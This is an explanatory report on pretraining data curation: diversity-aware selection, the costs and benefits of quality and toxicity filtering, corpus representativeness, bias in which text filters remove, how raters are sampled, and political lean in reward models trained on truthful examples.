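A developer that trains on a fixed number of tokens has to remove one page for every page it adds. Several methods from 2026 are designed to account for diversity when selecting which pages to keep.

The CuraWeb researchers, at the Chinese company Meituan, first loosened the handwritten rules that developers apply before any classifier. One common rule discards pages in which too few characters are letters. This rule is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes mathematics. The usual rules would have kept 33% of their documents, and the revised ones kept 87%. After removing duplicates, the team gave each document a value score $q$, for qualities such as knowledge and reasoning, and a diversity score $d$, which is higher for documents in sparse, isolated regions of the embedding space. They then sampled documents according to $0.6q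 + 0.4d$, strongly favouring the highest totals. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the result averaged 48.07% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25% with DCLM. After a trillion tokens, the lead was 1.95 points.

Diversity probably doesn't explain this lead. By the researchers' measure, CuraWeb has 19.6 effective topics, slightly fewer than DCLM. The largest gains were in general knowledge and arithmetic, which suggests that the recovered technical pages and the value scores account for much of the improvement. In a separate test, the model got worse when the team replaced the combined sampling with uniform sampling, but that change removed the value scores as well as the diversity scores.

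Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, optimise the Vendi score directly. They count two documents as similar if training on them would push a model's parameters in the same direction. From a large corpus they look for the subset that maximises

$$\alpha \ln(\text{average quality}) + (1-\alpha) \ln(\text{Vendi}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. Trying every subset is impossible, so they give each document a weight, adjust all the weights together in small steps, and keep the documents that end up with the highest weights. They trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged ten benchmarks. On DCLM, a random selection scored 52.5, selection for quality alone 53.0, for diversity alone 52.9, and for both 54.0. The combined selection won despite a lower average quality score than the quality-only one (2.95 against 3.18).

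On FineWeb, a less strictly filtered corpus, the combined selection scored 46.5, random selection 45.1, and selection for quality alone 44.6. Most of the 1.9-point gap between the combined selection and quality alone comes from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on which the quality-only model did unusually badly. Without BoolQ, the gap shrinks to about 0.6 points, and quality alone beats random selection.

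Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, select for diversity alone. Their program goes through the corpus in batches and repeatedly adds the documents with the highest leverage score,

$$\ell(z) = z^{\top}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}X^{\top}X + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} z,$$

where $z$ is a candidate's embedding, the rows of $X$ are the embeddings of the $n$ documents already chosen, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when $z$ points in a direction that the chosen documents rarely cover. This raised the Vendi score from 168 for a random selection to 204.

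Selecting text for diversity alone did worse than a good quality filter on general questions. When each method selected 40% of the web text, the average on seven benchmarks was 50.21% with DCLM's quality filter, 48.91% with leverage scores, which select for diversity, and 47.66% with random selection. Leverage scores did better than the quality filter at predicting computer code, with 2.56 bits per byte against 2.67 (lower is better). Random selection did worse than both on code, at 2.73, so Ma and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they call it a collapse caused by quality filtering. Their best compromise was to filter the web text for quality and add code selected for diversity.

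| Selection | Model and training text | Benchmark average | Average with the quality-filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CuraWeb* | 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 48.07 | 46.25 (DCLM) |
| *Spokes* on DCLM | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| *Spokes* on FineWeb | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| Leverage scores (diversity only) | 1.1 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 48.91 | 50.21 |

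The averages come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row. Combined selection usually raises the average by a point or two, but none of these benchmarks measures honesty or calibration.

### Training without a filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed budget and ask which text would give the best model with no limit on model size or training time. The title alludes to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", about how simple methods overtake human-designed ones as computing power grows.

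The researchers randomly sampled about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token pool of pre-2023 Common Crawl text, then made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
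| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaned, educational or synthetic text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and the best model was the largest one trained on the unfiltered sample. The smallest models showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered sample than on text from the four looser filters. Results on three benchmarks of easy questions were noisier but roughly the same. If anything, the tests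 favoured the filtered versions, because the test texts resemble what filters keep.

Because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million, which a large model would soon memorize, Mohri and colleagues also tested 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on this larger set still did worse than those trained on the unfiltered sample. They also repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Large enough models still did better without the filter, though they needed more passes over the text.

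The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the original sample. One was strings of meaningless made-up words, and the other was extra web pages with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the made-up words did less harm and the shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest beat the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, which gives the model something to learn. The advantage disappeared when models predicted the first word of a document, when they can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled.

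A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why size could matter so much. It treats each kind of text as a separate task and the language model as a matrix of rank $r$, which can represent at most $r$ independent tasks. The error it can't avoid, apart from noise, is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the number of independent tasks in the data and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the $j$-th strongest. A model with a small $r$ has to give something up whenever junk adds a task. Once $r$ reaches $\rho$, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing.

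This also helps to reconcile the result with an older finding from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which, as Mohri and colleagues summarise it, is that junk text substantially reduces how much knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model that is too small for its corpus has no spare capacity for junk, which fits the results for the 15-million-parameter models. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting the source website's name in front of each document significantly raises storage capacity, because the model learns which sites are rich in facts. A developer might therefore keep a wide range of text and label where it came from, instead of deleting the weaker sources.

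The unfiltered models' success says little about honesty. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction and easy questions, and they did no fine-tuning. A model can get better at both and still lie as readily as before. The researchers also grant that false text which looks just like good text could do harm, and that a model which reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They work out when a filter would help with such errors. Let $p$ be the share of the relevant training text that gives the right answer. Let $r$ now stand for the share of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right text that it keeps. The filter then improves the model's prediction of the right answer by

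$$-\ln\big(p + (1-p)\,r\big).$$

If half of the text is right and the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, the improvement is 0.29. If 90% of the text is already right, the improvement is only 0.05. A filter that scores reliable and unreliable news alike has an $r$ close to 1 for news, so the improvement is about zero. A very strict filter may even make things worse by removing nearly all the correct text on a rare question.

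Mohri and colleagues think $p$ is usually high. They searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones. But they picked subjects with rare keywords, and people seldom spread myths about the details of genetics, so the check is much weaker evidence about popular mistakes, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital.

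### Toxic text

Developers also filter out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, and this may have drawbacks too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a clean web corpus plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

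The base models became more toxic. On prompts about minority groups, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%. But the toxicity was easier to remove. The researchers tried to reduce it by asking for respectful output, steering the models' internal activations away from toxicity, and fine-tuning the models in two ways.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
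|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Strong steering made the models worse at predicting text in general, and the model trained on 4chan text got worse by more. Weak steering did hardly any damage. For steering, 4chan text helped most when it made up around 10% of the training data. It helped only a little for fine-tuning on examples.

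The researchers suggest that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those ideas. In a very small artificial model, the overlap for a rare kind of sequence shrank as that sequence's share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations recognised toxic text slightly but significantly better if the model had trained on 4chan.

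Other work from 2026 qualifies this finding. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages before training made models much less toxic with almost no loss on benchmarks, though the rewritten text lost some of its sarcasm and emotional force. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual medical tokens from the corpus made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, whereas removing whole documents did not. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is simpler than recognising toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports keeping some bad examples but suggests that developers may still need to remove especially harmful descriptions of how AI models behave. Li, Chen and colleagues leave open whether their result for toxicity extends to other unwanted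 traits, such as dishonesty.

### How the trade-off depends on compute

A developer with little compute relative to the available text can filter strictly without having to train on less text. If it can train on only 2% of the pages, for example, it can choose the best 2%. Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, in which no text repeats, fit this situation. A developer with more compute eventually runs out of good text and must either repeat the best pages or admit weaker ones. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, which Mohri and colleagues calculate is too few for a model with a trillion parameters, even if the developer reuses some of the text.

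*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, when good text was limited, loosening the quality filter consistently beat repeating the top 1% of pages, which contained only 26 million tokens. The best cut-off also changed during training. Early on, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality worked best, but after about 5 billion tokens, going down to the 90th worked better.

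Developers are probably still far from the point where they should drop the filter altogether. Mohri and colleagues estimated the compute needed to reach that point for RefinedWeb and the whole 240-trillion-token pool, once by fixing the number of training tokens per parameter and once by allowing four passes over the text. Both methods gave about $10^{30}$ operations. The researchers put today's largest training runs at around $5 \times 10^{26}$, so the threshold is some 2,000 times higher, and they cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small models. A billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over 10 billion tokens to do better without the filter, or roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is over a billion times less than the threshold. More AI-written pages or a different kind of model could raise or lower the threshold.

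Training a small model for longer does not have the same effect as using a larger one. With the smallest sample, an 80-million-parameter model eventually did better when trained on unfiltered text than on filtered text, but with the 10-billion-token sample it never did, however long it was trained. Someone building a small model to run on a phone should probably keep a strict filter even if they have plenty of compute. For a large model, developers should loosen the filter first where good text is scarcest, so a cut-off that suits English web pages may already be too strict for Welsh.

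## Whom should a corpus represent, and what does that cost in accuracy?

Whether developers should loosen a filter for Welsh depends partly on which people they want the corpus to represent. Statisticians call this group the target population and specify it before collecting any data. Developers can choose from several target populations.

A corpus meant to represent everyone alive needs text from people who seldom or never write online, and some of that text would have to come from recorded speech. Internet users are easier to reach, but many read far more than they post, so a crawl over-represents the few who write a lot. A company might instead aim to represent its model's users, whom it can study through its logs. But that group changes over time, and its current logs leave out people who stopped using the model because it couldn't handle their dialect. A developer may also want the corpus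 to represent published knowledge, a population of texts rather than people. Casual chat in Hindi would be a large part of a corpus representing everyone alive, but almost absent from one representing published knowledge.

Representativeness is easy to confuse with diversity. A corpus with equal amounts of text in ten languages, including Icelandic and Mandarin, is diverse, with an effective number of ten languages. But it doesn't represent the people who speak them, because Mandarin has far more speakers than Icelandic. A random sample of the emails that customers send to an electricity supplier represents that mail very well, but if 95% are about bills and 5% about moving house, the effective number of topics is only 1.2.

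### What can go wrong between a population and a corpus

Survey researchers use the term total survey error for all the errors that can arise between a target population and a published figure. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts this framework to data from online platforms. The errors fall into the two groups that FCSM distinguishes, representation and measurement, and most of them also apply to web text.

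| Side | Error | In a survey | In a web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Coverage | The list of phone numbers omits people without a phone | Some people never write online, or write only in private chats |
| Representation | Sampling | Interviewers call only some of the numbers | The crawler fetches only some of the pages |
| Representation | Nonresponse | People hang up | Site owners block the crawler |
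| Representation | Adjustment | Weights meant to correct the sample distort it | Filters and source weights change the mix |
| Measurement | Validity | The question doesn't capture the concept | A joke or an advertisement passes for a sincere statement |
| Measurement | Response | People misremember, or want to look good | Writers are mistaken, boasting or lying |
| Measurement | Processing | A clerk enters the wrong code | The extraction program drops a table or garbles a formula |

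The best-known failure of representation is from 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* asked 10 million people how they would vote for president. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) explain in *balance* that the magazine drew its sample from its readers and from telephone and club lists, which left out many poorer voters. Nonresponse seems to have biased the result even more, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. Web reviews probably have a similar problem, since satisfied customers have less reason to write.

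Pollsters try to correct such gaps by weighting responses, and developers do the same with small sources, but weighting can't add missing data. Sarig and colleagues note that if a survey of North America questions only people in the United States, no weighting is likely to make it describe Canadians. Similarly, if most of the Welsh in a crawl comes from translated official notices, tripling the weight of the Welsh text produces a model that writes Welsh in the style of those notices.

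*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear case of processing error in C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens from a 2019 crawl. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software had probably translated most of these. Software had also converted some older patents to text from scanned paper, which introduces misspellings and skips words.

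In a survey, each row of data is one person. Sen and colleagues point out that many online traces can't be tied to a person, and that organisations and automated accounts produce some of them. The number of documents is also a poor guide to the number of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* reports that 1% of the sites in OpenWebText, a corpus built from pages popular on Reddit, supply 75% of its documents. A corpus can therefore represent web pages well without being representative of the people who use the web.

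### Why a huge corpus can still be a poor sample

It is tempting to assume that a corpus of trillions of tokens must represent people well simply because it is so large. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how wrong this can be. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom a dataset includes $n$, so that the share included is $f = n/N$. Let $G$ be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for people who support a candidate and 0 for everyone else, and let $R$ be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The difference between the dataset's average and the population's average is then

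$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, G)}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being included and the quantity measured, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that quantity across the population. The second step holds because $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The identity is exact for any dataset, whatever the collection method, as long as the recorded values are correct.

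Suppose 230 million people can vote, half of them support a candidate, and 1% of all voters answer a poll. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.005, the error is $0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5$, or about 0.025, so the poll shows 52.5% support when the truth is 50%. The difference in response rates behind this correlation is hard to notice, since 1.05% of the candidate's supporters answer, compared with 0.95% of everyone else. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million replies as a random sample would calculate a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point.

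To see what the poll is worth, Meng asks how large a truly random sample would need to be to have the same average squared error. The answer is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

which here comes to about 400 people. More replies of the same kind don't help. If 2.1% of supporters and 1.9% of everyone else had answered, the sample would have doubled, but it would still have shown 52.5% and still have been worth about 400.

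A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated one of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large survey before the 2016 election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the calculation for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people whom the organisers had matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The matching did not remove the bias. The correlation was −0.0030 after a correction for turnout, compared with Meng's −0.0045. The 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than a random sample of 19 people would, and the 88 in Wyoming no more accurately than a random sample of 17. Part of this loss of accuracy arises because those two figures include respondents who didn't vote.

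If a crawler or filter favours certain documents, such as those in one dialect or those supporting one view, a crawl ten times as large with the same bias will have the same error in their share of the corpus. Reweighting the sources may hide the problem. A developer could then report the usual effective sample size, which falls when the weights are uneven, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this measure takes no account of any selection bias that remains.

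The identity concerns estimating an average over a population, whereas a language model learns how text continues in a given context, so it doesn't follow that a trillion tokens are worth 400 documents. When somebody asks a question in Welsh, the amount and quality of the Welsh text probably matter more than its share of the corpus. The identity is most relevant when a model has to reflect a population, such as when a user asks what people in a country think. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes a related criticism about surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, arguing that a big survey with a biased overall average can still be good for tracking trends, and that no single number describes a survey's suitability for every purpose. The correlation also leaves out every error on the measurement side.

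Another obstacle is that nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the dataset alone, because the dataset has no information about who was left out. Pollsters can calculate it once officials have counted the votes. An auditor of a corpus would need an outside benchmark, such as a census of languages, but no such benchmark exists for most properties of text.

### Whose text filters remove

Comparing a corpus before and after a filter is easier, and it shows what that one step does. Several teams have done this and generally find that filters are more likely to remove text by or about minorities and people far from the centres of publishing.

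C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in clusters of largely sexual content, and other clusters were about medicine or law. The corpus is also geographically lopsided. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States, and only 0.03% as many were hosted in Nigeria. Hosting location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in the United States.

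*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

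Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who made them, then ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. Here too, some quality filters mostly sorted pages by subject. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, their copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of those by home inspectors. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of pages by news correspondents survived. Filters that detect English often gave low scores to pages from Asia, partly because they misclassified foreign names as another language and partly because some pages were bilingual. One of these filters removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some expected biases didn't appear. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, and a country's wealth wasn't significantly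 related to its pages' scores.

Newer corpora show similar patterns. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, their term for the same variety of English, in 12 open corpora. It made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in the strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

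These percentages are uncertain because the classifier behind them is unreliable. When three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had labelled as African American Language, they found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so some of the 42% that the word list removed may not have been African American English either. The check also shows that counting documents isn't enough, because a model that learns a dialect from song lyrics and corporate social media posts learns a distorted version of how people talk.

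Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. A list of sexual words of the kind used for C4 flagged 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of cisgender people. Both rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Results depended heavily on the choice of filter. The same word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, but two trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the panel was small and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

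### What it costs to mirror people

Developers might accept these losses if the corpus became more accurate as a result, but there is little sign that it does. A developer who used GPT-3's filter, which doesn't favour reliable news, would have lost some of the writing from rural schools without getting a larger share of reliable news. In such cases the filter makes the corpus less representative without making it more accurate, so the two goals aren't really in conflict.

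Leaving people out can make a model less accurate. A tenants' forum may be the only place where anyone has described a particular landlord's trick, and a home inspector presumably knows more about damp than a news correspondent does. Leaving people out may also make the model less well calibrated. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) warns that well-calibrated predictions are hard to make when the process that produces the data changes between training and use. Such a change occurs when a model is trained on edited prose and then used by people who write in dialect. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it was not tested on chatbots.

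Representativeness conflicts with accuracy when the target population is wrong. If 30% of the statements about Australia's capital in a corpus name Sydney, a base model that fits the text perfectly will give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, and will be wrong 30% of the time if it samples its answers. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will always say "Canberra", and the misconception will do no harm. But if 70% of the text repeats a myth, a model that always gives the most likely answer will be wrong every time. A perfectly representative corpus therefore reduces accuracy most on questions that most writers get wrong.

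Lin, Hilton and Evans built the benchmark TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure this effect. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, chosen because some people would answer them wrongly due to a false belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The researchers wrote many of the questions to trip up GPT-3, so 58% is not an estimate of how often models were truthful in ordinary use. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at imitating the web, and called the resulting false answers imitative falsehoods.

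The result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from models with little or no fine-tuning, and among the later models that Ren and colleagues tested with MASK, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate. MASK covers different facts, though, so this isn't direct evidence that models no longer produce imitative falsehoods. TruthfulQA scores have also become hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for years and new models may have been trained on them. Dodge and colleagues found that for several other benchmarks, between 2% and 25% of the texts a model was supposed to produce appeared word for word in C4.

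A developer can reduce the conflict without deleting what mistaken people write. A model's training data needs to include the Sydney mistake for the model to recognise it, explain it or estimate how common it is. The harm comes when the model gives the mistake as its answer. Source labels could help prevent this, and so can raters during fine-tuning.

### Who the raters are and how developers ask them

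Raters are a sample too, usually of people who sign up for paid online tasks. Preference data are in effect survey results, so they are open to the same errors, including those caused by how a question is worded. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it.

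In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues measured how such details affect training data. They had 917 American crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone got the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Workers who saw both questions on one screen labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who checked all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language labelled 33.5% as hate speech. When workers did the two rounds in the opposite order, the share labelled offensive rose from 54.4% to 59.0%.

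The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. When tested on labels from all five layouts, the model trained on the one-screen labels was the worst at recognising offensive language. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77%, against 79–80% for the others. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. The experiment didn't include comparisons of chatbot answers, but opinions are more sensitive to wording than facts are, and judging which answer is better is largely a matter of opinion.

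For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples representative of the British and American populations, and had them rate answers from 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. They found that different people brought up different subjects and preferred different models, so a company that changes its raters may change which model is rated best.

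If all the answers on offer are similar, even a representative panel of raters can't express a preference for something different. In a study of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. To build the Community Alignment dataset, they therefore had a model write deliberately different answers to each prompt, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

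Whether a developer should want a representative panel depends on the question. Some questions, such as the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, have an answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. Suppose each member of the public has a 40% chance of judging such an answer correctly, independently of the others. The majority of a panel of 101 would then be right only about 2% of the time. With a 60% chance each, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A large panel is therefore more accurate than a single rater when most people judge the answer correctly, but less accurate when most people get it wrong. In that case, the developer should ask an expert, such as a pharmacist.

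Other questions are about what people want or find acceptable, and on these expertise gives no one the right to overrule everyone else. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, all current or former linguistics students, to judge texts. The three agreed substantially on whether a native speaker had written a text (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so one well-chosen expert could probably have answered that question. Their agreement on whether a text was stereotypical was no better than chance (−0.02), so no single member of the community could have spoken for the others about stereotypes.

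Many chatbot answers raise both kinds of question. A reply to a parent who is nervous about a vaccine, for example, makes claims about side effects in a tone that may be reassuring or condescending. If raters give the reply a single mark, a pleasant tone can make up for a false claim. A developer could instead have doctors judge the claims and a representative group of parents judge the tone, and reject any reply that the doctors find inaccurate, however much the parents like it.

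## Can training data be both accurate and politically neutral?

Having doctors judge an answer's claims and parents judge its tone works only if people agree on which parts of the answer are matters of fact, and on political subjects they often don't. People also mean different things by "objective" training data.

Some people call training data objective when it is accurate, and others when it is balanced, meaning that opposing views get similar space and treatment. Objectivity can also mean a fair process, in which the people who select the text follow stated rules and nobody with a stake in the result can interfere. A corpus may meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a debate transcript can give each side equal time and be full of false claims. If a campaign manager picks true statistics that flatter a candidate, the selection is accurate but neither balanced nor fair.

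Statistical agencies promise accuracy and a fair process. The US framework covers accuracy in its objectivity domain and treats freedom from political influence as a matter of scientific integrity, while the European Code has a principle of professional independence. Under the Code, the head of a statistical office decides on methods and the timing of releases, and the office announces release dates in advance, so a minister can't quietly hold back bad unemployment figures until after an election.

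Statistical agencies don't promise that their findings will help and hurt each party equally. A rise in unemployment embarrasses the party in government, but an agency that softened the figure to spare it would be falsifying the data. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. A statistical agency can likewise be neutral in procedure and aim, but it can't control which party its figures embarrass.

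### Do truthful examples make a model lean left?

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training for accuracy alone affects political balance. Earlier research had found that models shift to the left during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning data usually target helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, solely to rate true statements above false ones.

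The researchers used four datasets. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, FEVER has statements about people and things in Wikipedia, and SciQ has science questions. The fourth was a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that they had GPT-4 and Gemini write.

Before training, the researchers had GPT-4 list political keywords, read the examples that contained any of them, and removed those that were political. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset. They also used GPT-3.5 to check 1,000 examples per dataset and again found very little political content. They then trained reward models from Pythia, a family of open base models, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each run with five different splits of the data.

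TwinViews-13k is a test of political lean in reward models, made up of 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. On policing, for example, the left-leaning statement is that the police need reform to address racism and excessive force, and the right-leaning one is that they need more support and power. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones.

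In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward models leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left. The larger ones again leaned further, but the three models also differed in their training data.

It isn't clear why this happened. Leftover political examples are an unlikely cause, since there were few to begin with and the researchers removed those they found.

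Style could also explain the lean. If both false statements and right-leaning statements contain "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements with that word. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler program that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. It showed a similar lean on the statements that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may explain the reward models' lean on those statements. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

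The datasets might also contain a correlation between topic and truth, for instance if more of the true statements are about nature. But both statements in a TwinViews pair share a topic, so a preference for that topic would raise both scores. To score the left-leaning statement higher, the model would have to learn a subtler pattern, such as a way of writing about nature that is more common on the left. The simple program should have detected at least the most obvious patterns of this kind.

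The test pairs may be at fault. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen, while the right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Many conservatives would accept the statement about equal rights, so the pair compares a mild claim with a strong one. When Fulay and colleagues had a small model, Gemma, classify all the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only about a 65% probability of being conservative. However, GPT-3.5 classified nearly all of a smaller sample as intended.

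The lean could also come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One developer had trained two reward models with the same preference data, one on Llama and one on Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one variants of "Love". The researchers traced such differences to the base models, and found them again when they trained their own reward models on identical data. They measured preferences between values rather than parties, so their study doesn't explain Pythia's lean, but it makes pretraining a plausible source.

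Fulay and colleagues also did not train the same Pythia models on a control task unrelated to truth, such as telling long words from short ones. If models trained that way had also leaned left, training on truth would explain little of the lean. The researchers leave comparisons with other objectives to future work.

Training on truthful examples didn't produce politically balanced reward models, but the results by topic make the experiment weak evidence that accuracy itself pulls a model to the left. Adding each topic's effect to the overall lean in the researchers' regression shows that the truth-trained models favoured the left most on labour unions, by 0.23 points of reward. On climate change, where the scientific evidence supports one side, they favoured the left by only 0.07. They favoured the right by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxation.

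### How political is the training text?

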